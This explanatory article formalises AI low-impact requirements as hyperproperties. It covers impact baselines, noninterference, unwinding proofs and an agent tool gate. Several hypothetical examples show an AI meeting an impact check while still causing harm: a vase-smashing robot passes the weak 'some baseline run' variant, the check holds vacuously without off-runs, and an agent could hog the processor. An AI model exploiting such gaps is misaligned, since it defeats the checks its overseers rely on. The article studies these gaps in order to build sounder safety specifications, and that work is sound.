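# Low-impact requirements as hyperproperties: comparing what an AI system does with what would have happened without it

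## What does a low-impact requirement compare?

A low-impact requirement is a condition on an AI system that, while it acts, chosen features of the world must stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as the system doing nothing. AI safety researchers proposed it because nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, and a powerful system with a simple goal may ruin whatever the goal leaves out. The wiki entry *low impact* illustrates the worry with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron. A system with a working low-impact requirement would fill the cauldron and disturb little else.

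A low-impact requirement compares what happens with what would have happened without the AI system, so nobody can judge it from a single execution. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name "hyperproperties" for conditions on whole sets of executions, and computer scientists have since built logics and checking algorithms for them, largely for computer security. No published work seems to write an AI impact measure in one of those logics. Applying theorems about hyperproperties to impact measures requires exact definitions of those measures.

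### Baseline, difference, tolerance

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, fit most proposals into one formula. At time step t the system receives the reward

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world, R_spec is the reward that the designers wrote down, bₜ is the baseline state, d measures how far the world has drifted from that baseline, and λ sets how heavily the drift counts. A requirement keeps the baseline and the measure of difference and swaps the weight λ for a limit: d(sₜ, bₜ) must never exceed a tolerance ε.

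Replacing the penalty weight with a tolerance adapts the formula. With a weight, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, guard against this by capping the task reward but not the penalty. The weight is also hard to set. They consider starting with a weight so heavy that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they point out that designers might lower it a million times without effect and then, on the next step, skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. A tolerance has a direct meaning, for example that the vase may be at most five percentage points more likely to break, but a badly chosen one can do just as much damage.

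One argument for penalties is that they can allow an irreversible change that the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that breaks a vase because it is on the robot's shortest path with a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible change forbids both, whereas a penalty of the right size stops only the vase-breaking. A designer who prefers a limit has to get the same result by leaving the eggs off the list of features the limit covers. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) falls somewhere between a penalty and a limit. It keeps a penalty but calibrates its weight while the system runs, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations.

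The measure d needs a list of features because every action changes the world in some way. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) use feature functions, each of which turns a state into a number, and suggest as one possible measure the expected size of the largest gap between the actual and baseline values. They also relay an argument against choosing features by physical size. Suppose an AI works out that its actions will unbalance the Earth very slightly and, within a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be a tiny change by comparison. Choosing the features therefore requires some judgement about what matters, which is awkward for an approach whose appeal was that it could avoid such judgement.

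All three parts appear together in current work on software agents. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risk of such agents' actions, counts an action as having a side effect if two conditions hold. First, a designated external component (a financial ledger, a database, a security permission) must respond differently to the action than to a no-op, an action that does nothing. Second, the agent must be unable to reverse the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. The external components are the features, the no-op is the baseline, and the reversal limits serve as a tolerance.

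### The signal through the wire

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a probability, they imagine that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has low impact if the world given X is "not too dissimilar" from the world given ¬X.

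They make this precise by describing each possible world w with a very long list of variables. Their examples include the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, the air pressure in Dhaka, how bright the nights are on average at the South Pole and how fast Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and they want millions or billions more. Let V(w) be the list of values that the variables take in w. Worlds with the same list fall into the same cell and count as equivalent. The penalty is then the largest change in the probability of any cell:

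R = max over w of | P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X) |

The corresponding requirement is R ≤ ε. The AI only has to estimate R, so nobody has to measure the variables. Because there are so many of them, it is supposed to be very hard for a clever system to take over the world while keeping them all at the values they would otherwise have had.

The formula compares probabilities so that it counts only changes one could foresee from knowing X. For example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and therefore votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast had an enormous effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to call it high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election and nobody could have predicted which way.

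It follows from the formula that taking the maximum over single cells can miss large changes. Suppose that with the AI off the world is equally likely to end up in any of a million cells, and with the AI on it is equally likely to end up in any of a million entirely different cells. The probability of each cell changes by one in a million, so R is only 0.000001, although the two worlds have no cell in common. With billions of variables there are vastly more cells, so R could be smaller still. An AI that forces the world into one particular outcome would still produce a large R, and Armstrong and Levinstein probably had that case in mind, but a catastrophe spread thinly over many possible outcomes would pass. Comparing the probabilities of all sets of cells fixes this. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one thing that could work, and they try other measures too. One is the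 size of the random share of the evidence that an ideal reasoner would need, perhaps fifty years later, to tell whether the AI had ever been on.

The paper's use of conditional probability adds a complication. If the gas does block the signal, the engineers will notice and probably try again, so the possible worlds given ¬X include some with a second attempt. The paper acknowledges this, and a footnote adds that a causal comparison may be better if one cares about what X causes rather than what it is evidence for. The causal comparison is easy to state in a world model with explicit actions, because one can run the model twice from the same state, once with the AI system's behaviour and once with the baseline's. The wire and the gas are then unnecessary.

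This kind of requirement also blocks effects that people want. The proposed remedy exempts the AI's message, O, by conditioning both probabilities on it, so the requirement compares P(V(w) | X, O) with P(V(w) | ¬X, O). Under ¬X, a random message generator replaces the AI so that O still has nonzero probability. The requirement then places no limit on the content of O, so it does not rule out a dangerous message.

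### Three baselines

"Never switched on" is one of several possible baselines, and Krakovna and colleagues show in small simulated worlds how the choice changes what a system has reason to do. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was at deployment. It gives a robot in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant a reason to take a dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing since deployment. It gives a robot that has earned its reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt a reason to put it back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action. It removes the reason to put the vase back, but it misses delayed harm unless the comparison also follows both worlds, with and without the action, into the future.

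Lindner and colleagues note that doing nothing differs slightly from never existing, because a system's presence can influence its surroundings. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model the agent's absence separately by adding a set of transition probabilities for the case in which nobody deploys it, alongside those for each action. Inaction can also be unsafe. A car that stops steering on a highway crashes, and Lindner and colleagues regard the design of safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

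### Why guaranteed-safe AI has a use for the clause

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call AI systems guaranteed safe if they come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a bound or an estimate. Formally, a specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates.

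The outcome then depends on whether the specification mentions the right things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a robot that optimises a utility function with some attributes missing. Optimisation can push the missing attributes down until the loss outweighs the gain on the attributes that the function includes. If the robot only visits states that leave the missing attributes as they were, the incomplete utility function agrees with the true one on those states, so this kind of overoptimisation cannot happen. They concede that it is difficult to make a robot hold constant a presumably large set of unidentified attributes.

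Learned world models make it more likely that a goal omits something the system can change. Engineers who wrote planning models by hand usually wrote the goal too, and it covered whatever the model could change. When the model is learned from data, according to *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, the people who set the goals may not know all of its aspects, so they leave possible side effects unmentioned. A low-impact clause covers these by default. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple similarly argues for specifying only the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, and leaving "value" unspecified.

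Dalrymple and colleagues do not ask for low impact by name. They come closest when discussing "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. Their example is an AI with no incentive to influence any part of the external world. That is a condition on incentives, and it allows no influence where a low-impact requirement would allow a little. They say that a specification may contain causal counterfactual queries and even hyperproperties, which reward functions typically cannot express, but they do not connect this with impact. They also want specifications that can be completely satisfied, so that the pressure to optimise eventually eases. A tolerance for impact would meet that demand, unlike an unbounded penalty.

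An appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper gives a causal definition of harm that is closely related to a low-impact requirement. It uses a causal model in which every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, plus a default utility, the normal level for the situation. An event x causes harm if the actual outcome falls below the default and some alternative event x′ would have led to a better outcome. The default works roughly like a baseline, but because it is a level of utility, an improvement never counts as harm, whereas a plain distance between features counts change in either direction. The definition also requires somebody to supply the utilities. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a starting point and say that implementing it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

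The world model has to supply both sides of any such comparison. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review that draws on 163 works, concludes that good predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors at any stage from observation to feedback can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that are also open to formal analysis. Researchers working on language-model agents, however, have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). For example, ToolEmu replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions can be found without doing damage.

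### Models, traces and complexity classes

A world model that includes chance is usually represented as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single state, the model is deterministic. Labels on the states record the features of interest. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far, possibly at random; papers on verification call it a scheduler. A trace is the sequence of labelled states along one execution. An MDP and a policy together determine a probability distribution over traces, so a low-impact requirement on an MDP compares the distribution under the AI system's policy with the distribution under a baseline.

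Temporal logic adds words for time. At a given moment of a trace, "always φ" is true if φ holds at that moment and at every later one, and "eventually φ" is true if φ holds then or at some later moment. Logicians write "always φ" as □φ or G φ, and "eventually φ" as ◇φ or F φ. "Always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ".

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm stops on every input with the correct answer. The classic undecidable problem is whether a given computer program ever stops. Complexity classes group decidable problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems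 solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and EXPTIME contains those solvable in exponential time, 2 to the power of some polynomial. Each class contains the one before it. P and EXPTIME are provably different, but nobody has proved that any two neighbouring classes are different. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it.

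Verification takes a model and a formula as input, and the models get large quickly. Twenty independent yes-or-no features give about a million states.

### The vase, the robot and the cat

A vase stands on the left shelf. A robot may leave it there or move it to the right shelf. A cat then jumps onto one of the shelves, and the vase breaks if it is on that shelf. The only observed feature is "broken". Let q be the probability that the cat picks the left shelf.

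As an MDP, this has seven states: the start, two states for where the vase stands after the robot acts, and four end states that the world never leaves.

| Vase stands | Cat lands | Label | Probability if the robot leaves the vase | Probability if the robot moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | broken | q | 0 |
| left | right | none | 1 − q | 0 |
| right | left | none | 0 | q |
| right | right | broken | 0 | 1 − q |

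The probability of "eventually broken" is q if the robot leaves the vase alone and 1 − q if it moves the vase, so moving it makes a difference of |2q − 1| relative to the inaction baseline. If the cat is equally likely to jump either way, q = 1/2 and the difference is zero. The robot then meets the requirement at any tolerance, even though for any given jump the vase breaks on one shelf and survives on the other. If the cat jumps left nine times in ten, moving the vase cuts the probability of breakage from 0.9 to 0.1. The measured impact is then large, at 0.8, even though the change is entirely an improvement. A designer who cares only about breakage can count increases in the probability of "broken" and ignore decreases.

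The other baselines give different numbers for the same robot. Compared with the starting state, when the vase is whole, a robot that does nothing already shows a difference of q, caused entirely by the cat. If the tolerance is smaller than q, the robot has a reason to interfere with the cat. The stepwise baseline gives zero for any q. Right after the robot's only action, the vase is whole whichever shelf it is on, and by the time the cat jumps, the baseline branches off from a world where the vase has already moved. Following both branches past the jump gives |2q − 1| again.

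## Why can a single execution not show that the requirement is met?

A recording in which the robot works, the cat jumps onto the left shelf and the vase breaks does not show whether the robot had any impact. The vase might have broken even with the robot switched off, in which case the robot made no difference, or it might have survived, in which case the robot broke it. The recording would be the same in both cases. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives definitions precise enough to prove this.

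### Sets of traces and sets of systems

Clarkson and Schneider model a system as a non-empty set of infinite traces, one for each way an execution can go. If an execution stops, they repeat its last state forever. An MDP under a policy yields such a set if we collect the traces that can occur and ignore their probabilities.

A trace property is a set P of infinite traces. A system T satisfies P if all of its traces belong to P (T ⊆ P). Examples include the rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file and the rule that every request eventually gets a response. Whether a complete trace belongs to P depends only on that trace, not on what else the system might do.

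A hyperproperty is a set H of sets of traces, which amounts to a list of acceptable systems. A system T satisfies H if T ∈ H. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the difference between trace properties and hyperproperties with response times. "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a trace property. If the mean is taken over all executions together, the condition is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because a slow execution is acceptable as long as the others are fast enough to keep the overall mean below 1 second.

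A system satisfies a trace property P exactly when it satisfies the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of P. Low impact could therefore be stated as a hyperproperty and still be equivalent to a trace property.

### Three houses

A system that satisfies a trace property P still satisfies it after losing some of its traces. Merging two systems that satisfy P also gives a system that satisfies P, because if T ⊆ P and T′ ⊆ P, then T ∪ T′ ⊆ P. Logicians who interpret temporal formulas over sets of traces call this behaviour flatness. *A Remark on the Expressivity of Asynchronous TeamLTL and HyperLTL* (2024) defines a logic as flat if a set of traces satisfies a formula exactly when each trace in the set satisfies it alone. According to *Team Semantics for the Specification and Verification of Hyperproperties* (2017), flatness is equivalent to closure under both subsets and unions. So if two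 systems satisfy a condition but their union does not, the condition is not a trace property.

*On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (2020) gives the example of a condition that requires an event to happen at the same moment in every trace. A system whose only trace has the event at the first step satisfies this condition, and so does a system whose only trace has it at the second step, but a system with both traces does not.

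Low impact fails in the same way. Suppose the only feature is whether the vase breaks, the tolerance is less than 1, and a run with the robot on must have the same outcome for the vase as a run with the robot off whenever the cat does the same thing in both. A trace records whether the robot is on, which way the cat jumps and the state of the vase, but not which shelf the vase stands on. In all three houses below, the cat jumps left.

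| House | Vase starts | Robot, when on | Result with robot on | Result with robot off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | leaves the vase | broken | broken |
| B | right | leaves the vase | whole | whole |
| C | right | moves it to the left | broken | whole |

Houses A and B meet the requirement because the robot makes no difference there. House C violates it, but its trace "robot on, cat left, broken" also occurs in House A, and its trace "robot off, cat left, whole" also occurs in House B. Suppose some trace property P captured the requirement. P would contain every trace of Houses A and B, and therefore both traces of House C. House C would then satisfy P even though its robot breaks the vase, so no such P exists. The union of Houses A and B also violates the requirement, since it contains both of House C's traces. This union can be pictured as a house where something the traces don't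 record determines where the vase stands.

The same table shows why judging runs one at a time fails. A rule that rejects "robot on, broken" wrongly rejects House A, where the cat did the damage. A rule that rejects "robot off, whole" wrongly rejects House B, where nothing happened. A rule that accepts both traces wrongly accepts House C, where the robot did the damage.

### Runs that refute

If one run is not enough, how many are? Clarkson and Schneider picture an observer who watches a system produce its states one by one and may reset it at any time to start a new execution. After any finite time, the observer has a finite set M of finite traces, called an observation. M is a prefix of a system T if each trace in M is the beginning of some trace of T.

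A hyperproperty H is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, if every system outside H has some observation M as a prefix such that every system with that prefix is also outside H. M is a "bad thing" in the sense used for ordinary safety properties, because an observer can see it in finite time and nothing that happens later can repair it. If M never needs more than k traces, H is k-safety. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1, and k = 2 covers the conditions whose every violation can be shown by two finite runs.

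A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if every observation is a prefix of some system in H, so no finite observation can rule H out. A bound on mean response time over all executions is hyperliveness, because an observer who has seen only slow responses may not have seen the fast ones yet. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of one that is hypersafety and one that is hyperliveness, and only the hyperproperty that all systems satisfy is both.

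Outside a model nobody has the observer's reset button, which is why the world model has to supply both runs.

### Where the baselines fall

Nobody seems to have sorted impact baselines into Clarkson and Schneider's classes, but their definitions are enough to do it.

When the baseline is the starting state, Naiff and Goel write bₜ = s₀ for every time step t. The condition d(sₜ, s₀) ≤ ε compares two states of the same trace, so it is a trace property. It is also a safety property, because any violation can be seen in the finite part of the trace up to the first step where the difference exceeds ε. A recording of one run can therefore show that the run violates the condition or, if the recording is complete, that the run satisfies it. Both runs in House A violate the condition because of the cat, so the robot again has a reason to interfere.

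The inaction requirement applies to every pair of runs in which the robot is on in one and off in the other. As long as the environment has supplied the same inputs to both, their features must stay within ε of each other at every step. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2020) analyzes a similar security condition called reactive noninterference, under which two runs must produce the same outputs as long as they have received the same inputs. In its example of a violation, both traces have an input and an output at the first two steps and an input at the third, but only one has an output at the third, and nothing after that step matters. The same argument works when "same outputs" is replaced with "features within ε". If two runs violate the inaction requirement, they can be cut off at the first step where their features are too far apart,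 and any system that can begin both runs this way also violates it. The inaction requirement is therefore 2-safety, and the example of the three houses shows that it is not a trace property.

The classification as 2-safety depends on the words "at every step". Suppose the robot lifts the vase down to dust the shelf, and the designer accepts any difference that eventually disappears. Then no two finite runs prove a violation, because the robot might put the vase back at the next step. The requirement still depends only on pairs of runs, so it is a 2-hyperproperty as defined in *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013), but only a pair of infinite runs can show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe the same problem for a security condition that forbids one run to stop while its partner goes on forever, because a run that has not stopped yet may still stop.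 A deadline, such as "back on the shelf within ten steps", makes the requirement 2-safety again.

It also matters what counts as an input. Suppose the robot's noise makes the cat jump to the left shelf, where the vase stands, while with the robot off the cat always jumps to the right. If the jump is an input, the two runs have different inputs from that moment on, so the requirement no longer compares them, and a robot that breaks vases by frightening cats satisfies it. Treating the jump as an input assumes that the robot cannot influence it. Where that assumption is false, the jump is an effect, and the inputs are the earlier events that the robot cannot influence.

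The stepwise inaction baseline skips only the latest action, so the requirement compares pairs of runs that agree up to step t − 1 and then diverge. Two finite runs are enough to show a violation, so this requirement is also 2-safety. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues let both runs continue with inaction after step t. The agent might never produce either of these longer runs, so the model must allow the switch to be turned off in the middle of an execution.

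A designer who does not want to match inputs might require only that, for every run with the robot on, there is some run with the robot off whose features stay close. This requirement is much weaker. Suppose the vase is on the left shelf and the cat can jump either way, so the vase sometimes breaks with the robot off. A robot that smashes the vase every time, just as the cat jumps, meets the requirement because each of its runs resembles one in which the cat broke the vase.

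This variant is neither a trace property nor 2-safety. Trace properties and safety hyperproperties still hold when traces are removed, but this condition can fail: if we remove the run in which the cat breaks the vase, the robot's run has no matching run. In general the condition is hyperliveness, because any observation can be extended by adding an off-run that imitates each on-run. A tester who has seen the robot smash vases therefore can't rule out an unobserved run in which the cat would have smashed one too. Clarkson and Schneider prove the corresponding result for a family of security conditions they call possibilistic. In the survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) warns that a formula can count as "temporal safety" without being hypersafety. This can happen when its core is a safety condition such as "always close" but the quantifiers in front of the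 core include "there exists a run".

For deterministic models the distinction between "some" and "every" can disappear. Noninterference is a security condition under which commands from users with high clearances have no effect on what other users see. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, the report that preceded the longer paper, classed its original definition as hypersafety although it has the form "for every run there is another run". In 2009 they restricted the claim to deterministic state machines. The report had applied the condition only to deterministic systems, so adding a few runs could make a violating system nondeterministic, which would put it outside the condition's scope and undo the violation. Something similar holds for low impact. If a deterministic world model accepts every sequence of environment inputs with the robot off, each sequence has exactly one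 off-run, so "some off-run with the same inputs" means the same as "every off-run with the same inputs".

In a deterministic model without environment inputs, a designer can compute the inaction baseline b₀, b₁, b₂, … before the robot acts and write it into the requirement. The condition d(sₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε then compares one trace with a fixed list, so it is a trace property. The example of Houses A and B does not contradict this, because each house now has its own requirement, with a list that ends with a broken vase for House A and a whole one for House B. Each requirement therefore applies to only one model, and a designer who changes the model has to compute the list again.

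The same method works with inputs, provided that the trace records them and the model is deterministic. A monitor can feed the recorded inputs to a simulation in which the robot does nothing, and compare the result with what happened. This still compares two executions, but the second is now computed as part of the specification instead of being produced by the system, so the verdict depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

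Lindner and colleagues describe a problem with using a single trajectory as the baseline. In a chaotic environment, the actual trajectory will differ considerably from the baseline, but such an environment is also very sensitive to disturbances unrelated to the agent. They suggest comparing probabilities instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, so that outside disturbances average out.

Clarkson and Schneider represent probabilistic systems by including the transition probabilities in the states, so that each trace records how likely its steps were. They apply this to probabilistic noninterference, which requires every observable trace to be equally likely from any two starting states that look alike to an ordinary user. A violation consists of all the finite runs that contribute to the probability of one such trace. If the system has finitely many states, this set is finite and the condition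 is hypersafety. If it has infinitely many, the set may be infinite, and then the condition may not be hypersafety.

A single run also cannot show that the robot stays within a limit on how much it may change the probability that the vase breaks within ten steps. Showing a violation takes enough runs to estimate that probability closely both with and without the robot, which is far more than two runs in all but the smallest models.

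### Off-runs have to exist

A hyperproperty is a condition on a set of traces, so whether it holds depends on which set is chosen. To test the inaction requirement, the set must include runs with the robot off. The traces that the deployed robot can produce include no such runs. With no pairs to compare, the requirement holds vacuously for every robot, even one that breaks everything in the house. Under the "some baseline run" variant, every robot fails on the same set, even one that does nothing, because there is no baseline run to compare its runs with.

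The remedy is to give the model an extra input, set to on or off at the start, that puts the AI system's policy in control when on and the baseline's when off. Every sequence of environment inputs that can occur with the system on must also be possible with it off. Clarkson and Schneider made a comparable assumption in 2008, when they treated noninterference as a property of systems that are deterministic and total with respect to inputs, meaning that every input is possible at every point.

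The vacuity problem arises because a safety hyperproperty that holds for a system still holds when traces are removed. Clarkson and Schneider value this property, which suits engineers who work by stepwise refinement, starting from a loose description of a system and narrowing it down. But one way to narrow a model is to delete all the runs with the robot off, and the requirement then no longer restricts what the robot does. The condition that the off-runs are present cannot be part of any safety hyperproperty, because removing traces can violate it. Designers have to check it separately, and again after each refinement.

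The meaning of "off" is a separate choice. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2021 blog post by Kosoy about an agent that can hand the decision to a human at every step. The reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always does so, so in a model of this kind "off" would mean that the human decides everything.

An alternative is to keep two models, one with the AI system and one without. Clarkson and Schneider show how to turn conditions on several systems, such as that they do the same job with different internals, into conditions on a single system. This system is the product of the others, and each of its states combines one state from each of them. According to *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (2022), MultiLTL, a logic that Goudsmid and colleagues introduced in 2021, covers hyperproperties that involve several finite-state models. With two models, a designer is less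 likely to accidentally lose the runs without the AI system, but has to keep the models consistent about everything else.

### A label that fits everything

Calling low impact a hyperproperty may seem to say very little. In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider reported that they had "not been able to find requirements on system behavior" that fall outside the concept, and the longer paper makes this true by definition. A system is a set of traces, so any condition on systems picks out a set of sets of traces, which is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider also asked in 2008 whether another level of sets would add anything. It would not, because any system either satisfies a set of hyperproperties or does not, and the collection of all systems that satisfy it is itself a hyperproperty.

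The objection is right that a designer learns only that low impact is a condition on systems from the label "hyperproperty" alone. The subclass is much more informative. Because the inaction requirement is not a trace property, even a detailed log of what the AI system did cannot show that the requirement is met unless something else supplies the baseline. Because the requirement is 2-safety, a tester can demonstrate a violation with two finite runs, and a verifier can check the requirement as an ordinary safety property of two copies of the model running side by side, a construction called self-composition.

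The subclass also determines whether a requirement that holds in a loose model still holds when the model is made more precise. If the inaction requirement holds in a model that leaves the cat's behaviour open, it still holds when somebody learns more about the cat and rules some of its behaviour out. The "some baseline run" variant may stop holding. A robot that smashed the vase and passed because the cat might have done it fails once its owner finds out that the cat never goes near the left shelf. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, but one of its refinements always outputs the secret bit.

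Koleini and colleagues refine the classification by the order of the quantifiers "for every run" and "there is a run" at the front of a condition. Conditions that begin only with "for every run" form the lowest level, which includes the inaction requirement. The "some baseline run" variant is one level up because it switches once from "for every" to "there is". In 2013 they knew of no security condition that needed more than one switch. Finkbeiner reports that, for models without chance, each additional switch makes checking exponentially harder.

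Finkbeiner also names robustness, a much older hyperproperty that resembles low impact. Robustness is the engineering guarantee that a system will stay close to its expected trajectory when disturbances enter it. With low impact, the AI system is the disturbance, and the rest of the world has to stay close to its expected trajectory.

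## How does noninterference in computer security relate to zero impact?

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 for computers shared by people with different clearances. High-level users, who handle secrets, do not interfere with low-level users if the low-level users would see exactly the same things had the high-level users never entered a command. If the AI system is the high-level user and the protected features are what the low-level users see, noninterference requires the protected features to be exactly as they would have been had the AI system done nothing. This is a low-impact requirement with the inaction baseline and a tolerance of zero. No published work seems to make this translation, and parts of it need care.

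### Deleting the AI system from the history

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, defines noninterference for a machine that changes state whenever a user enters a command and shows each user some output. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if removing G's commands from a sequence of commands never changes the output G′ sees after it. The model assumes that the starting state holds no secrets, that information enters only through commands and that users learn things only through their outputs.

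Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the deletion as a function called purge. For an AI system his condition becomes

features(run(s₀, α)) = features(run(s₀, purge(α))) for every sequence of actions α

where run(s₀, α) is the state that the world reaches from the starting state s₀ after the actions in α, and purge(α) is α without the AI system's actions. Suppose the vase stands on the left shelf, the robot moves it to the right shelf, and the cat jumps left. The vase survives. Deleting the robot's action leaves only the cat's jump, and the vase breaks. The robot has interfered, although the owner is presumably grateful.

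Purging the AI system's actions shortens the history, which matters if the model counts time in steps. If a robot spends three steps polishing a table, the clock ends three steps ahead of where it would be in the purged history, so any feature that depends on the clock differs. Designers can avoid this by making the passage of time an action of the environment, because purge keeps the environment's actions. But purge keeps even the environment actions that the AI system provoked, so designers have to build reactions such as the cat's jump at the robot's noise into the rule that computes the next state, rather than treat them as environment actions.

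Noninterference also covers every sequence of actions that the AI system could perform, including those its policy would never choose. A robot that could move the vase but always leaves it alone has zero impact, yet it fails noninterference because some possible sequence of actions moves it. Noninterference therefore guarantees zero impact under any policy. To state zero impact for one particular policy, a designer can build that policy into the machine and leave the AI system a single command, "switch on". Deleting that command gives Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the world in which the AI never turns on.

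### Checking one step at a time

Checking noninterference directly requires comparing the features after every possible history. Noce (2015) points out in *The Generic Unwinding Theorem for CSP Noninterference Security* that histories can be indefinitely long. With four possible actions, there are about a trillion histories of just twenty steps. In *Unwinding and Inference Control*, Goguen and Meseguer (1984) presented a technique called unwinding for proving noninterference from conditions on single steps.

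Rushby's version uses a relation s ~ t between states, meaning that s and t are alike as far as the protected features are concerned. It has to be an equivalence relation, so if s is like t and t is like r, then s is like r. The theorem has three conditions:

- Output consistency: if s ~ t, the protected features are the same in s and t.
- Local respect: if the AI system acts in state s, the next state is like s.
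- Step consistency: if s ~ t and the same action happens in both, the next states are alike.

The proof runs the full history and the purged history side by side from the same starting state. When the next action belongs to anyone other than the AI system, both runs perform it, and step consistency keeps their states alike. When it belongs to the AI system, only the full run performs it. Local respect ensures that the new state is like the old one, which was like the purged run's state, so the two runs are still alike. By induction, the final states are alike for a history of any length, and output consistency then gives them the same protected features.

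In the vase example, a designer might try two relations.

| Condition | Alike if both vases are whole or both broken | Alike if, in addition, both vases are on the same shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Output consistency | holds | holds |
| Local respect | holds: moving a vase does not break it | fails: moving a vase changes its shelf |
| Step consistency | fails: if the cat jumps left, only a vase on the left breaks | holds |

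No other relation can meet all three conditions either, since the theorem would then prove noninterference in a house where the robot does interfere. Rushby also proves the converse, that every machine satisfying noninterference has such a relation.

Unwinding also detects the delayed breakage that the simple stepwise baseline misses, because step consistency requires two states treated as alike to stay alike whatever happens next.

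Rushby then applies the theorem to access control, in which a table lists the storage locations that each party may read and those that it may change. For an AI system, his conditions mean that it may not change any protected location, and that every location read by a party that may influence the protected features is also protected. If the cat can break the vase, and the cat's behaviour depends on the food bowl, the bowl becomes protected. Whoever fills the bowl may then influence the vase, so everything that person looks at becomes protected too. Requiring zero impact on one vase can therefore easily rule out changes to most of the house.

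### An agent that acts only through a gate

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) applies the same kind of proof to AI agents. In its framework, an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof shows that the call respects an agreed contract, such as a travel budget.

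The proofs rely on models of what each tool can do. If the agent could change things by other means while a tool was running, the models would also have to cover those changes, and so would depend on which agent was present. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore define reference executions, in which the same tool runs on the same input but the agent's own steps are suppressed. The host computer and external services keep running, and time passes as usual. Suppressing the agent's steps plays the same role as purge in noninterference.

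An appendix describes each moment of a tool call by the state of the world, the contract's records, and the internal states of the running tool, the host and the agent. The world, the records and the tool's internal state form the protected part. The proof needs two conditions:

- NI1: a step by the agent leaves the protected part unchanged.
- NI2: if a step by anyone else changes the protected part, the same change is possible from any other configuration with the same protected part, without a step by the agent.

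The isolation lemma follows by induction. For every partial run of a tool call with the agent present, some reference run starts in the same configuration and ends with the same protected part. When the agent takes a step, the reference run stays where it is, which is allowed under NI1. When anyone else takes a step, the reference run can take matching steps by NI2, or none if the protected part did not change. NI1 corresponds to Rushby's local respect and NI2 to his step consistency. Therefore, anything engineers establish about a tool's effects in reference executions holds for every agent, including a hostile one.

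The lemma's conclusion has the weak "some baseline run" form. The vase-smashing robot could satisfy that form, but NI1 excludes it because smashing the vase changes the protected part. As stated, though, the two conditions concern only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If an agent uses so much of the processor that a tool times out more often, both conditions can still hold, provided the tool can also time out without the agent. Ruling this out would require a condition on probabilities, such as probabilistic noninterference.

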